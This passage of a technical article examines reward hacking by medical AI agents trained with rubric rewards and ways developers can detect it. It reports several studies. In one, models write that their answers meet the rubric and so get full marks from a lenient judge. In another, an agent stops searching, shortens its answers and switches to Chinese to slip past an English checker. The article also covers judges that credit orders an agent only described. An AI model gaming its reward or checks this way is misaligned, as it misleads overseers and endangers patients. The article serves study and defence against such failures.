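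The gap followed the panel's reward closely, with a correlation of 0.91 to 0.97 within each run. With the weak judge, the gap peaked partway through training and then leveled off or reversed, while the training reward kept rising almost to the end. Developers could use that peak to decide when to stop training. But the benefit was small in the medical runs with the weak judge. Stopping at the gap's peak would have given up at most 0.13% in panel reward, compared with 0.45% to 1.81% for stopping at the training reward's peak.

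The more serious limitation is that the gap measures only how well the model has learned the rubric. If the rubric rewards the wrong things, the gap still closes as the model learns them. This appears to have happened in the medical run with the strong judge, where the gap kept closing until the end of training.

### What a stronger judge did not fix

When the three panel models compared answers from that run using the rubric, they preferred the trained model on 85.8% of questions. Without the rubric, they preferred the untrained model on 78.4%. They also rated the answers from 1 to 7 without the rubric:

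| Quality | Untrained | Trained with the strong judge |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

Mahmoud and colleagues attribute this to what the rubrics leave out. About 90% of the weight was on criteria that reward including something, and less than 9% was on criteria about being correct or avoiding something. The trained model met 42.5% of the inclusion criteria, up from 27.6%, but its results on the other criteria fell slightly. Safety disclaimers, such as advice to consult a healthcare provider, improved most, from 25.6% to 60.4%. A model can add such a disclaimer to almost any answer without working out how urgent the problem is.

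The answers also nearly tripled in length and contained more false claims. However, meeting more of the inclusion criteria had almost no correlation with the share of claims that were false. The number of false claims seems to have risen mainly because longer answers make more claims.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* disputes this explanation and attributes the problem to the weighted sum. Its best evidence is that grouping the same criteria, without rewriting them, raised appropriateness from 26.0 to 34.9. But another of its experiments supports Mahmoud and colleagues. That experiment kept the weighted sum and added one criterion requiring the answer to address the question, stay in scope and suit the person asking. Appropriateness rose to 34.2, almost as much as with grouping. By the paper's formula, the new criterion carried between a sixth and a third of the total weight.

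The paper doesn't count this as part of its method, because the criterion measures nearly the same thing as the appropriateness score. That is reasonable when comparing methods, but a developer who wants better answers has no reason to leave such a criterion out. Both explanations are probably partly right, and neither change came close to restoring the original 54.1.

Both studies also took their training rubrics from RubricHub, so their results may partly reflect the peculiarities of that collection. A weighted sum doesn't always do harm. When *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* trained a model on writing tasks, the model's score on a general version of appropriateness rose by 16 points, though the paper has no firm explanation for the rise.

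### Answers that claim to be correct

A model can also get credit by stating that its answer meets the requirements. *OPD Before RL* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) reports this on science questions. One question asked for a derivation in statistical physics. The model stated that its answer contained the full derivation, was at least 7,000 words long and met the rubric criteria. The judge, Qwen3-32B, gave it full marks, although the derivation was missing. A differently trained model wrote out formulas and scored 0.648.

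By step 600 of reinforcement learning, a keyword search flagged 75.2% of the first model's answers for language of this kind. Wang and colleagues had the same judge regrade the flagged answers, this time telling it not to credit such claims by themselves and to quote supporting text. The average score over all answers fell from 0.830 to 0.404. Only 0.02 of that drop came from an automatic check of the quotations, and the rest came from the judge's new verdicts. So the judge could recognize most of the empty claims when given the right instructions. It had originally given all eight answers full marks in 41.2% of the groups, so the rubric reward could not favor the ones that contained a real derivation.

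Wang and colleagues suspect that the behavior began before reinforcement learning, when the model learned to imitate answers from a larger model that had the rubric and instructions to maximize the score. Some of those answers may have claimed to meet the criteria, and reinforcement learning then rewarded the claims. When the smaller model instead learned from the larger model's word-by-word feedback on its own attempts, the search flagged only 1.7% of its answers.

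The model also got undeserved credit in a separate run without the instruction to maximize the score. It learned to write outlines that told the reader to provide an explanation or discuss an example, and the judge credited them. Regrading lowered that run's average score from 0.677 to 0.362.

### From single answers to agents

All three studies trained models to write a single reply, so their percentages may not hold for an agent that questions a patient over many turns. A weighted sum works the same way in both settings, though, and a judge may still credit a claim without checking it. An agent could write in its notes that it had ruled out every warning sign when it had never asked about them. In a simulated clinic, the judge or a fixed rule can catch this by checking the action log.

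There is some direct evidence from an agent that works in several steps. Ji, Kwak and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes a Medical Checker Trainable?*, trained Qwen2.5-7B to search medical literature before answering health questions. It had no patient to interview, but it could choose when to search and when to stop. A checker split each answer into claims and compared them with the retrieved text. The reward was

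R = answer score × (1 + checker score) + format penalty.

A supported claim counts as +1, a neutral one as 0 and a contradicted one as −1.5, each multiplied by the checker's confidence in its verdict. The checker score is the average of these values. With full confidence, an answer with three supported claims and one contradicted claim gets (3 − 1.5) ÷ 4 = 0.375, while an answer with one safe, supported claim gets 1. If the two answers have equal answer scores, the one-claim answer gets about 45% more reward, because its multiplier is 2 rather than 1.375, even though it gives the patient less information.

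With GPT-4o-mini as the checker, the agent took a series of shortcuts, and each fix led to another:

| Reward or limits in use | Shortcut | Next fix |
|---|---|---|
| Checker alone | Average answer shrank from 394 to 130 characters | Penalty for missing or very short answers |
| With the length penalty | 98% of answers used no search | Bonus of 0.1 for searching |
| With the search bonus | Average answer shrank again, to 141 characters | Limits on searches, checks and turns, set by difficulty |
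| With the limits | 64.4% of answers were in Chinese | Instruction to answer in English |

Ji and colleagues think the agent switched to Chinese because the checker worked in English and was less likely to find a contradiction in Chinese text. Instructing the agent to answer in English stopped the switching. The most worrying shortcut for a clinical agent is that it stopped searching and answered from memory, even though its reward was meant to encourage it to use evidence.

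A checker can also fail by giving no useful signal. Ji and colleagues tried another model that labeled at least 97% of claims as neutral, so the checker score was close to zero whatever the agent wrote. A small classifier marked 54% of claims as supported and didn't trigger the series of shortcuts. Ji and colleagues conclude that a moderate signal is safer than a strong one.

The evidence for that conclusion is thin. They trained each version only once, and the difference in answer quality between the classifier and GPT-4o-mini was small enough to be noise. With Qwen3-4B as the agent, the same classifier marked 85.3% of claims as supported, a strong signal, but the shortcuts didn't appear. Their training curves also show shorter answers, less searching and a drift away from English in a single run without any of the fixes. The shortcuts may therefore have developed anyway, without each fix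 causing the next shortcut.

*DOCTOR-R1* (Lai, Liu and colleagues, 2025) trained an agent that talks to a simulated patient for up to ten turns. A judge scores every turn on eight qualities, including safety, medical accuracy, information gathering and empathy. The turn's reward is a weighted sum of the eight scores, unless a serious failure triggers a veto. The agent also receives up to 1 point at the end for its diagnosis.

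Scoring every turn gives the agent another way to make up for a wrong decision, because it can earn the same easy points repeatedly. If the eight qualities have equal weights and the rewards add up across turns, raising empathy from neutral to excellent adds 0.125 per turn, or 1.25 over ten turns, more than a correct diagnosis earns. The agent could earn this credit each time it repeats a sympathetic sentence, unless the judge penalizes the repetition.

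The agent's empathy score on MAQuE, a benchmark of medical consultations, rose sharply, from 43.2 in the untrained model to 63.2 after training without the per-turn reward and 93.8 with it. The share of relevant information it gathered rose much less, from 33.5% in the untrained model to 36.1% without the per-turn reward and 38.5% with it. Diagnostic accuracy rose from 49% in the untrained model to 52% without the per-turn reward and 60% with it, so the reward came with better decisions as well as kinder language.

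These results don't show that the agent was reward hacking. Five people without medical training also preferred its conversations for empathy, which suggests that the improvement wasn't just a quirk of the automatic judge. But an average empathy score doesn't show whether the agent responds to what the patient just said or offers the same reassurance every turn. Counting repeated phrases in the transcripts would help.

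## Detecting shortcuts in rubric curves and action counts

An agent that takes a shortcut can match the total score of one that does the work, but it usually gets there differently. Some of its scores rise while others fall, and it may use fewer questions and tests. Developers can look for these signs in five steps:

1. Log the score on every criterion, or group of criteria, separately.
2. Count the agent's actions by type (questions, examinations, tests, orders and commitments).
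3. Split the results by how much danger the patient is in.
4. Compare the agent with a null agent and with an oracle, or with expert clinicians where nobody can compute an oracle.
5. Read a sample of the trajectories.

A program can log rubric scores and count actions throughout training with little computation. Reading trajectories takes a clinician's time, so it makes sense to wait until the scores and counts indicate which ones to read.

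### A rising total with falling parts

Suppose a simulated clinic scores each episode on four equally weighted rubrics, and training changes the averages as follows. The numbers are invented.

| Rubric | Before training | After training | Effect on the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final action | 0.60 | 0.66 | +0.015 |
| Evidence gathered | 0.60 | 0.40 | −0.050 |
| Safety checks | 0.60 | 0.50 | −0.025 |
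| Format | 0.20 | 1.00 | +0.200 |
| Total | 0.50 | 0.64 | +0.140 |

The total score rises by 0.14 because the format rubric adds 0.20, while the average of the other three rubrics falls from 0.60 to 0.52. A developer who checked only the total and the final action would see improvement in both, but the per-rubric curves show that the agent now gathers less evidence and skips more safety checks.

Training lowered two scores even though they were part of the reward, possibly because every extra question is another chance to break the format. The agent would then gain more reward from clean formatting in short episodes than it would lose on evidence and safety.

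A real training run produced similar curves. *battisiBotv2*, a 2026 hackathon project, used GRPO to train a three-billion-parameter model to plan orthodontic treatment as a series of 24 aligners. Over 300 training steps, the format score climbed fastest and the mean reward rose from about 0 to about 0.8. The terminal score stayed at −1 because the agent never completed a full 24-stage plan. The project's page nevertheless presents the rising mean as its main evidence that the agent learns.

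If the five components range from −1 to 1 and have equal weight, their average can't exceed 0.6 when one of them is −1. The plotted mean must therefore omit the terminal score or give it little weight. A score that is −1 in every rollout has no effect on GRPO's advantages, so the agent learned nothing from it. The page later gives a terminal reward of 0.86 on 250 held-out patients, after another round of fine-tuning, without explaining the jump from −1.

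Separate curves can also be evidence of real progress. In the run by Liévin and colleagues, the documentation score reached its ceiling almost at once, much as format does in the invented log. But the history-taking score then rose steeply for about 75 steps, diagnosis and management kept improving, and conversations became longer. An agent that was only collecting easy points would probably have stopped improving once its documentation score reached the ceiling.

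### Logging each rubric in OpenEnv

Hugging Face's *Rubrics* is a tutorial in the documentation for OpenEnv, an open-source framework for building training environments. In OpenEnv, a rubric is any code that takes the agent's action and the resulting observation and returns a score. Developers can combine rubrics into larger ones, for example with a weighted sum, and each component stores its latest score.

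The function `named_rubrics()` lists the components by name, so a training program can record all their scores after each episode. A developer can also attach a hook, a function that runs whenever a component returns a score. Neither method changes the reward.

A developer can also use rubrics only for monitoring. If the environment calculates its reward another way, it can still run the rubric, ignore the total, and log the component scores. The invented clinic could log its safety checks this way without training on them. The agent would then have no direct incentive to game the safety score, so the score would be a more independent check.

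Logging rubric scores at every step can distort the curve. Some OpenEnv rubrics score only a finished episode and by default return zero at every earlier step. If a hook records every step, a five-action episode that earns 0.60 is logged as four zeros and a 0.60, for an average of 0.12. A two-action episode with the same final score averages 0.30. The curve would more than double if episodes shortened from five actions to two, even if final scores stayed the same. To avoid this, the developer should log these rubrics only at the last step.

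OpenEnv can also run components in sequence and stop at the first one that scores zero. A later component's curve then covers only the episodes that reached it. If the agent starts getting past the early components on harder cases, the later curve can fall even though the agent hasn't become worse at any case.

### Counting actions as well as shares

In the invented log, the average episode also becomes shorter:

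| Action | Count before | Count after | Share before | Share after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | 3 | 1 | 60% | 50% |
| Tests | 1 | 0 | 20% | 0% |
| Commitments | 1 | 1 | 20% | 50% |
| All actions | 5 | 2 | 100% | 100% |

The commitment share rises from 20% to 50% only because the episode shrinks from five actions to two. The agent still commits exactly once per episode. It also asks two-thirds fewer questions, but their share falls only from 60% to 50%. A plot of the action mix should therefore always include the counts.

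Average counts can also hide large differences between attempts. In the anticoagulant task designed by Murphy and Saenz, the untrained model asked an average of 2.76 questions per case, almost exactly the oracle's expected 2.77, but its one-question rate was 74%. If that is the share of attempts with exactly one question, the other attempts must have averaged nearly eight, in a task with only six findings to ask about. So the model usually stopped after one question and otherwise seems to have repeated itself. A histogram of questions per attempt would show this pattern.

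### When the agent talks instead of acting

*Healthcare AI GYM for Medical Agents* (Jeong, 2026) describes an environment that covers ten clinical domains, with more than 3,600 tasks, 135 tools and 828,000 passages of medical text. During reinforcement learning, the agent's responses kept getting longer while it used its tools less often. Work that should have taken several turns collapsed into a long monologue in a single turn. Interpreting this collapse requires the curves for both response length and tool use.

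The agent wrote more while using its tools less, but someone who saw only the response lengths might take the increase for deeper reasoning. Jeong attributes the collapse to a reward that comes only at the end of an episode and so gives little guidance on the earlier steps. Final accuracy alone would not have revealed the problem, because ordinary GRPO still reached high accuracy on some benchmarks, although its response lengths swung widely and it took a long time to settle.

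Jeong's remedy, TT-OPD, adds a training signal at every turn from a teacher model, whose weights are a running average of the agent's and which also receives information about the episode's outcome. Training moves the agent's word choices towards the teacher's in successful episodes and away from them in failed ones. The method scored best on 10 of 18 benchmarks and averaged 3.9 percentage points above the model without reinforcement learning. That gain includes any improvement ordinary GRPO would have produced by itself.

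Jeong's model card for a nine-billion-parameter version, hosted by FriendliAI, compares the two on a pair of medical exam benchmarks:

| Measure | Untrained | GRPO | TT-OPD |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA: accuracy | 80.96% | 83.69% | 83.97% |
| MedQA: episodes without an answer | 9.30% | not given | 1.15% |
| MMLU-Med: accuracy | 85.89% | 85.83% | 86.69% |
| MMLU-Med: episodes without an answer | 6.73% | not given | 0.73% |

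On MedQA, ordinary GRPO achieved most of the gain without the remedy. According to the card, most of the improvement came from the agent giving an answer more often, rather than from better reasoning. The figures fit this explanation, since the share of questions answered rose by about 8.2 percentage points but the share answered correctly rose by only 3.0. If the agent's accuracy on the other questions stayed the same, it got about 37% of the newly answered ones right, not far above the 25% expected from guessing among four options.

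Guessing makes sense on an exam that gives no credit for blank answers, but in a clinic it would mean committing to an answer too early. A falling no-answer rate would make this habit look like progress.

The trained agent used almost all of its five turns, as the untrained model had, and its median output length fell from 206 to 187 characters. So this version shows no sign of the monologues. But the card doesn't include these figures for ordinary GRPO, so they aren't evidence that the remedy prevented a collapse. According to the card, the gain is also not evidence that the agent learned to use what it retrieves. An agent can keep making tool calls without benefiting much from the results, and this can't be detected by counting the calls.

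### Splitting by risk

Murphy and Saenz's diagnostic agent improved on average while getting worse on emergencies, which is the usual reason to report results for high-risk patients separately. Averages can also improve while the worst errors stay just as common. In Liévin and colleagues' adversarial test cases, the share with an urgency score of at least 4 out of 5 rose from 90.0% to 96.5% after training. But the agent assigned too low a level of urgency to eight of 200 patients (4.0%) before training and nine (4.5%) after. Training seems to have improved decisions that were already fairly safe.

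A better result for high-risk patients can come from a shortcut. In the anticoagulant task, outcome-only training raised the average reward for patients at high risk of a clot from 0.396 to 0.627, while questions per case fell from 2.76 to 1.40. In their audit, Murphy and Saenz attribute this to an aggressive policy that gathers little information. An agent that readily gives full treatment will do well with patients who need it, even if it knows little about them. The harm falls on patients who are likely to bleed, so their results need checking too.

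### What an agent can score without working

The null agent on MedAgentBench showed how many points an agent can earn by doing nothing. Suppose an agent in the invented clinic immediately commits to the most common action, in perfect format, and is right half the time. It scores 0.50 for the final action, 1.00 for format and nothing for evidence or safety, for a total of 0.375. The trained agent's 0.66 for the final action is therefore only 0.16 higher than the score an agent can get without any work-up.

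An oracle's score marks the top of the scale. The oracle beat the best fixed action by 0.161 in Murphy and Saenz's diagnostic task, but by only 0.075 in their anticoagulant task. With a gap that small, even a perfect work-up barely improves the average reward, so the reward is a poor guide to whether the agent is doing one, and the developer has to rely more on action counts and trajectories.

### Seven audit labels

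Murphy and Saenz also check each policy for seven faults. The last column of the table lists where an auditor could look for each one.

| Label | Meaning | Where to look |
|---|---|---|
| Blind commitment | The agent commits without asking for anything relevant to the decision | Questions asked, compared with a list of relevant findings |
| One-question collapse | It repeatedly commits after one question when the oracle needs more | Histogram of questions per episode |
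| Premature commitment | It commits before obtaining the findings needed to support the decision | Findings required for each action |
| Unsupported escalation | It chooses an urgent action without the required evidence | Findings obtained before each urgent action |
| Hedging | It overuses a middling action that suits common cases and avoids the correct high-stakes decision | Final actions, compared with the oracle's |
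| Over-gathering | It asks for far more than the oracle, especially for low-risk patients | Question counts by risk group |
| High-risk regression | It gets worse on high-risk patients even when the average improves | Reward by risk group, before and after training |

Several labels can apply to the same agent. For example, an agent that routinely admits emergency patients after one question is committing prematurely, hedging, and collapsing to one question.

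The definitions use words such as "repeatedly" and "substantially" without numeric thresholds, so two auditors could label the same agent differently. Auditors should set the thresholds before seeing the results. Most of the labels also depend on which findings a decision requires, and clinicians would have to determine that for real cases.

### One good attempt in twelve

Murphy and Saenz's support@12 measure is the share of cases in which at least one of twelve attempts comes within 0.03 of the oracle's reward. It can stay at 1.00 while the agent's typical attempt gets much worse.

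If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in twelve is 1 − (1 − p)¹². This gives:

| Success rate per attempt | Expected support@12 |
|---|---|
| 90% | 1.00 |
| 50% | 1.00 |
| 30% | 0.99 |
| 10% | 0.72 |

An agent's success rate could fall from 90% to 30% and support@12 would barely change, even though a real patient gets only one attempt.

This appears to have happened with the refill requests. Support on the seven high-risk cases was 1.00 after supervised training and stayed there after outcome-only GRPO, although the average reward on those cases fell from 0.195 to 0.032. Seven good attempts out of 84, one for each patient, would have been enough to keep support at 1.00. Ranking by support would also place the GRPO model above the untrained model, which had a support of 0.00 on the same cases but a much higher average reward of 0.151.

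The two measures moved in opposite directions in another experiment. Murphy and Saenz trained a diagnostic model on examples that included few emergencies, and on 14 high-risk cases it had a support of 1.00 and an average reward of −0.285. Further training that rewarded informative questions raised the average reward to 0.092 but cut support to 0.14. The model made fewer disastrous decisions but rarely did as well as the oracle.

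Support@12 is more useful before training, because GRPO can only reinforce behavior that the model sometimes produces. If none of the twelve attempts succeeds, the model probably needs better examples first. After training, the success rate of a single attempt is a better measure of what a patient would get.

### Shortcut or efficiency?

An agent may ask fewer questions because it has learned which ones matter. Kim, Tan and Kim (2026), in *Diversity Over Frequency*, found a case where a fall in tool use did little harm. Their agent could zoom in on parts of a photograph before answering questions about where objects were in space. During training, the share of attempts that used the zoom fell from about 20% to 2%, while the agent's accuracy ended at 59.2%, up from 54.5% for the original model. They then trained it again under different conditions:

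| Training | Attempts using the zoom at the end | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 2% | 59.2% |
| Zoom banned throughout | 0% | 58.1% |
| Bonus for correct answers that used the zoom | 100% | 59.9% |
| Varied attempts encouraged | 3% | 62.9% |
| Varied attempts encouraged, zoom banned | 0% | 57.8% |

Bringing the zoom back into every attempt added only 0.7 points, so the agent had not lost much by dropping it. Kim and colleagues argue that the tool acts as scaffolding, which helps the agent learn early in training and becomes less necessary later. The 1.1-point drop from banning the tool under ordinary training is weak evidence for this, since two training runs could differ by that much by chance. The 5.1-point gap between the two runs that encouraged variety is more convincing. Tool use also fell in a separate experiment on medical images, and a bonus for using tools added less than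 a point there too.

But their agent had the whole photograph in view from the start, and zooming only made details easier to see. A clinical agent has to ask for information it doesn't have. Training can't teach it which blood pressure pill Wendi takes, so it can safely stop asking only if the answer wouldn't change what it should do.

Evaluators can test this directly by taking episodes in which the trained agent committed early, revealing the findings it used to ask for, and having the oracle or a panel of clinicians choose the best action again. The agent has become more efficient if the best action rarely changes, but it is taking a shortcut if the best action often changes, particularly for high-risk patients. The agent shouldn't make this judgment itself, because it may also have lost the ability to use the findings.

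How often an agent can acceptably skip questions that would have changed its decision depends on the stakes. Under Murphy and Saenz's reward, skipping two questions avoids a 0.06 penalty, while treating an emergency correctly instead of admitting the patient adds 0.75. If the answers would move the agent from admission to the correct treatment in more than 8% of cases, skipping the questions lowers the average reward. A hospital might set a much lower limit, since the designers chose the 0.75.

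### Faults the curves miss

A per-rubric curve can only show a fault that some criterion covers. When *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* added a needless high-risk test to answers, the reward barely changed because no criterion penalized it. An action count could reveal that fault in a simulated clinic, but it wouldn't reveal a wrong dose or a warning that the patient can't understand.

Rare cases are hard to see even with a separate curve. If 3% of patients have an emergency, a batch of 64 episodes contains about two of them, and their curve jumps around too much to interpret. A fixed test set with many emergencies works better. To be 95% confident that an agent fails in fewer than 5% of emergencies, a developer would need to see about 59 independent cases without a failure, but Murphy and Saenz's diagnostic test set had only two.

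If a judge makes the same mistake every time, the rubric curve rises smoothly as the agent learns to exploit that mistake. Hugging Face recommends using the same rubric for training and evaluation, which is convenient but leaves such mistakes in place. For a similar reason, Liévin and colleagues treat outside benchmarks as their main evidence. They also had clinicians compare the trained and untrained agents on 97 cases without knowing which was which. The clinicians preferred the trained agent in 87.6% of cases overall, and in 90.7% for the completeness of its information gathering. This is good evidence that the agent improved in ways clinicians recognize, but 97 cases provide little evidence about rare dangerous errors.

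Developers also monitor entropy, a measure of how varied the model's word choices are. *battisiBotv2* treats a gradual fall from 0.92 to 0.62 as a sign of healthy learning. But Wang, Gui and colleagues found in *RAGEN-2* that entropy can stay stable while a model's reasoning follows a fixed template that ignores the input. A clinical agent could word its questions differently each time and still ask every patient about the same three things.

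Reading trajectories side by side would quickly expose that agent, especially if the patients have different complaints. The sample should include short episodes with high scores, where a shortcut is most likely, and some chosen at random, since shortcuts may also occur in episodes the numbers don't flag. Reviewers should judge each decision before they learn whether it was correct.

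## Safety rubrics: gates, vetoes and grouped criteria

A developer who finds a shortcut in the curves has to change the reward, or further training will reinforce the shortcut. Under a weighted sum, easy points can make up for a dangerous omission. Safety rubrics try to prevent this by combining the criteria in other ways.

Suppose ten criteria of equal weight cover Wendi's case. Three of them form a group about the cause of her swelling. The agent should name lisinopril, tell her to stop taking it, and explain how long the swelling may last. Telling her to stop is safety-critical because another dose could bring the swelling back in her throat. An agent that meets the other nine criteria but omits this one scores 0.9 under a weighted sum. If a group counts only when the agent meets every criterion in it, the agent loses credit for all three and scores 0.7. With a safety gate on this criterion,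 it scores 0.

| What the agent does | Weighted sum | Grouped criteria | Safety gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misses only the advice to stop the drug | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0 |
| Misses only how long the swelling may last | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| Meets only the advice to stop the drug | 0.1 | 0 | 0.1 |
| Meets nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Grouping increases the penalty for both omissions, but it gives the dangerous one and the harmless one the same score. The gate scores them differently. However, it also gives a nearly complete consultation the same score as no response, and a lower score than a response that says only "stop taking lisinopril". That is defensible when a hospital is deciding whether to use an agent. In training, it discards information, because an agent that made one mistake is much closer to good practice than one that did nothing.

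### HealthCraft's safety gate

*HealthCraft* (Dent, 2026) applies a safety gate to simulated emergency medicine. The environment, released in May 2026, is a hospital record system with 3,987 linked records and 24 tools for searching, calculating, placing orders, and discharging or transferring patients. Its 195 tasks average about twelve criteria each, two or three of them safety-critical (2,255 and 515 in total).

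Many of the tasks use pairs of conditions that look alike but need different treatment. A heart attack and a tear in the wall of the aorta can both cause severe chest pain, but a blood thinner that helps treat a heart attack can kill a patient with a tear. A typical safety-critical criterion is that the agent did not order a blood thinner while a tear was still possible.

The reward for an episode is

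R = 0, if the agent fails any safety-critical criterion;
R = criteria met ÷ all criteria, otherwise.

An episode counts as passed only if the agent meets every criterion. Dent ran two frontier models of early 2026, both since replaced by newer ones, three times on each task:

| Measure | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Episodes with a safety failure | 27.5% | 34.0% |
| Average reward | 0.634 | 0.546 |
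| Episodes passed | 24.8% | 12.6% |
| Tasks passed in all three attempts | 13.8% | 3.1% |
| Multi-step workflow episodes passed | 1.0% | 0.0% |

Dividing the average reward by the share of episodes without a safety failure gives about 0.87 for Claude and 0.83 for GPT-5.4. So when the models passed the safety gate, they usually met most of the criteria but seldom all of them.

Dent attributes the collapse on multi-step workflows to the gate. These tasks contain many safety-critical steps, such as checks before a transfer, and a mistake on any one of them reduces the reward to zero. The gate can explain the low reward but not the low pass rate, because an episode must meet every criterion to pass, with or without a gate. The models met only about 40% to 60% of the criteria on these tasks. An agent with an independent 60% chance of meeting each of twelve criteria would pass 0.2% of episodes.

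One of the published counts also looks wrong. Each model ran 99 episodes across the 33 workflow tasks, so a 1.0% pass rate is a single pass. At least 32 tasks therefore had no passes, but the paper reports 21. The result is still good evidence that neither model could get through a long workflow without a mistake, though it is weaker evidence of how many of those mistakes were dangerous.

### Checking orders against the action log

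A gate makes each verdict on a safety-critical criterion matter much more. Suppose a judge wrongly fails 2% of the safety checks that an agent should pass. With ten checks per episode, a perfectly safe agent gets zero in 18% of its episodes. If the judge instead passes a check that the agent failed, an unsafe episode can get a high score.

HealthCraft avoids some of these mistakes by checking orders against the action log. A program can look up whether the agent ordered a blood thinner, so a persuasive note can't change the answer. But a language model still judges 63.5% of the criteria.

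To test how reliable those judgments were, Dent rewrote 44 of the judged criteria as log checks and regraded the same episodes. The judge and the log checks disagreed on 63 of 264 verdicts. In 46 of those, more than one in five of the judge's passes on these criteria, the judge had credited an action without a matching successful tool call in the log. Six of the 63 disagreements involved safety-critical criteria, and five of those six were of this kind.

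In training, this mistake would let an agent earn the same reward for describing an order as for placing it. The figure of 46 comes from a program that sorted the disagreements, and clinicians have not yet confirmed it. A log check can also find nothing because it looks for the wrong thing. The same audit attributed two disagreements to checks that looked for the wrong tool or setting and five to mismatched drug terms.

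Dent therefore recommends only ten of the 44 log checks for use in a reward now. Those ten agreed with the judge in every audited episode, so they would not have corrected any of the 46 mistakes. They could still help in training, where an agent might learn to exploit the judge on criteria that the judge currently gets right.

A log check also needs a rule for orders that fail. HealthCraft's simulator rejected valid orders for blood products because of a software fault, and Dent didn't want to penalize the agent for that. The first version of the rule counted any failed call as an attempt, so it gave credit to a GPT-5.4 episode in which the agent kept leaving out a required field and never sent a valid order. An agent trained with that rule could have collected points for orders that no hospital system would accept. The final rule gives credit for a failed order only when the simulator caused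 the error.

Six other software faults had distorted earlier scores. The evaluator ignored some order details, the tools rejected valid calls, and some tasks lacked records that their criteria required. Duplicated instructions crowded out clinical information, a loading error could leave the agent with five medical conditions to consult instead of 370, and the system marked transfers as complete too early. After Dent fixed all six, Claude's average reward fell from 0.730 to 0.634 and GPT-5.4's rose from 0.264 to 0.546.

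Claude was ahead of GPT-5.4 both times, although Dent describes the change as a re-ordering of the two models. Claude's lead shrank from 0.47 to 0.09. Even that lead is uncertain, because each model judged the other's episodes and one may have been a more lenient judge.

The fault in reading orders is the most relevant to reward hacking. When Dent regraded the old episodes after the fix, 602 verdicts changed from met to unmet. The evaluator had been giving credit for orders with the wrong details, and training with that version would have reinforced such orders.

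### What a gate costs in training

GRPO learns from differences in score between rollouts of the same case, and a gate can remove those differences by setting every score to zero. Suppose a case has ten safety checks and the agent passes each one 70% of the time, independently. The chance of passing all ten is 0.7¹⁰, or 2.8%. In a group of eight rollouts, the chance that none passes all ten is (1 − 0.028)⁸, or about 80%. The agent learns nothing from such a group because all the advantages are zero.

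| Safety checks | Pass rate per check | Rollouts scoring above zero | Groups of eight with only zeros |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 70% | 34% | 3% |
| 10 | 70% | 2.8% | 80% |
| 10 | 80% | 11% | 40% |
| 10 | 90% | 35% | 3% |

Of the other 20% of groups in the 70% example, about nine in ten have only one rollout that scores above zero. Dividing by the standard deviation then gives that rollout an advantage of about +2.6, whether it scored 1.0 or 0.5. The agent learns that this rollout was better than the other seven, but nothing about how well it met the remaining criteria. To learn the difference between a safe answer and a good one, the agent needs at least two scores above zero in the same group, and only about 2% of all groups have them.

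Real checks aren't independent. An agent that reads the right part of the chart may pass several at once, which makes all-zero groups rarer. HealthCraft's tasks also average only two or three safety-critical criteria, so the models Dent tested would pass the gate often enough to learn from most tasks. All-zero groups would still be a problem in the multi-step workflows, where almost every episode fails the gate, and for smaller models that fail more checks.

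The table suggests two remedies. A developer can apply the gate only to a few criteria that are dangerous to fail, or first train the agent on worked examples until it passes each check about 90% of the time.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* measures this loss of training signal for single written answers. In one version of its reward, an answer earned credit only if it met the whole checklist. In about two-thirds of the groups of answers, every answer then received the same reward, so the model learned nothing from those groups. It evidently still learned from the rest. Its coverage was somewhat lower than when the criteria were split into several smaller groups (33.5 against 35.0), and its appropriateness was the same. The loss could matter more for an agent in a clinic, where each rollout is a whole consultation and takes longer to produce.

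### Rewarding restraint without judgment

Most of HealthCraft's original tasks require the agent to do something. Dent later added ten that mostly call for holding back, such as not ordering a head scan for a child with a minor bump. In a pilot, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4 met 92.9% of all the criteria on these tasks, compared with the 65% Dent had expected. They met 96.2% of the "did not do X" criteria and 89.9% of those that required an action.

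An agent can meet a "did not order a head scan" criterion without examining the child. Judging by the published pass rates, about half of the 82 criteria on these tasks must be like this, and a null agent would meet them all. If they include every safety-critical criterion, the null agent would also pass the gate every time and earn nearly half the points.

Dent warns that training on such criteria would teach a model to avoid particular actions rather than to exercise clinical judgment. With GRPO, the criteria would have little effect by themselves, because a criterion that all the rollouts meet adds the same amount to every score and cancels out. They become dangerous when combined with a gate. Suppose seven rollouts investigate a difficult case and each makes one forbidden order, while the eighth does nothing. The gate sets the seven scores to zero and the eighth scores perhaps 0.5, so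 training reinforces doing nothing. The penalty for inaction that Mantravadi and colleagues used would help only a little, since a single tool call avoids it.

These criteria are still useful in testing because they identify dangerous errors that can't be seen in an overall pass rate of 92.9%. In four of six episodes, the models started insulin for a patient with alcoholic ketoacidosis and normal blood sugar, which could have lowered the sugar dangerously. In two of six, they ordered a clot-dissolving drug for what looked like a stroke before correcting the low blood sugar that was causing the symptoms.

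One way to keep the protection without paying for inaction comes from image generation. *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (2026) uses a one-sided veto:

adjusted reward = reward − v × max(reward, 0)

Here v is 1 if a checker detects a known exploit and 0 if not. A detected exploit cancels any positive reward, but avoiding it earns nothing. HealthCraft could do the same by keeping its "did not" criteria in the gate and leaving them out of the average. A null agent would then score zero whenever all the remaining criteria require an action. An agent that had good reason not to order a scan could still earn points for examining the child and recording why the scan was unnecessary.

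*CARE* (2026), a method for training general language models, also multiplies the reward by zero when an answer breaks a rule against reward hacking. But its formula seems to add to the score when an answer follows those rules, so a model could still earn easy points from them.

Dent did not train an agent on HealthCraft's reward, so we don't know whether the gate would make an agent safer, make it passive, or teach it to satisfy the judge. Dent also did not compare the gate with a softer penalty, weight the restraint criteria differently, or test directly for reward hacking, and leaves these to future work. HealthCraft could also mislead an agent in training, because its patients never get worse while the agent waits, and repeating an order can create a duplicate without warning.

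### ProRubric's grouped criteria

ProRubric, the method that *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* proposes, divides a checklist into two to five groups. In triage, the groups might cover ruling out emergencies, the work-up, and where the patient should go next. The reward is

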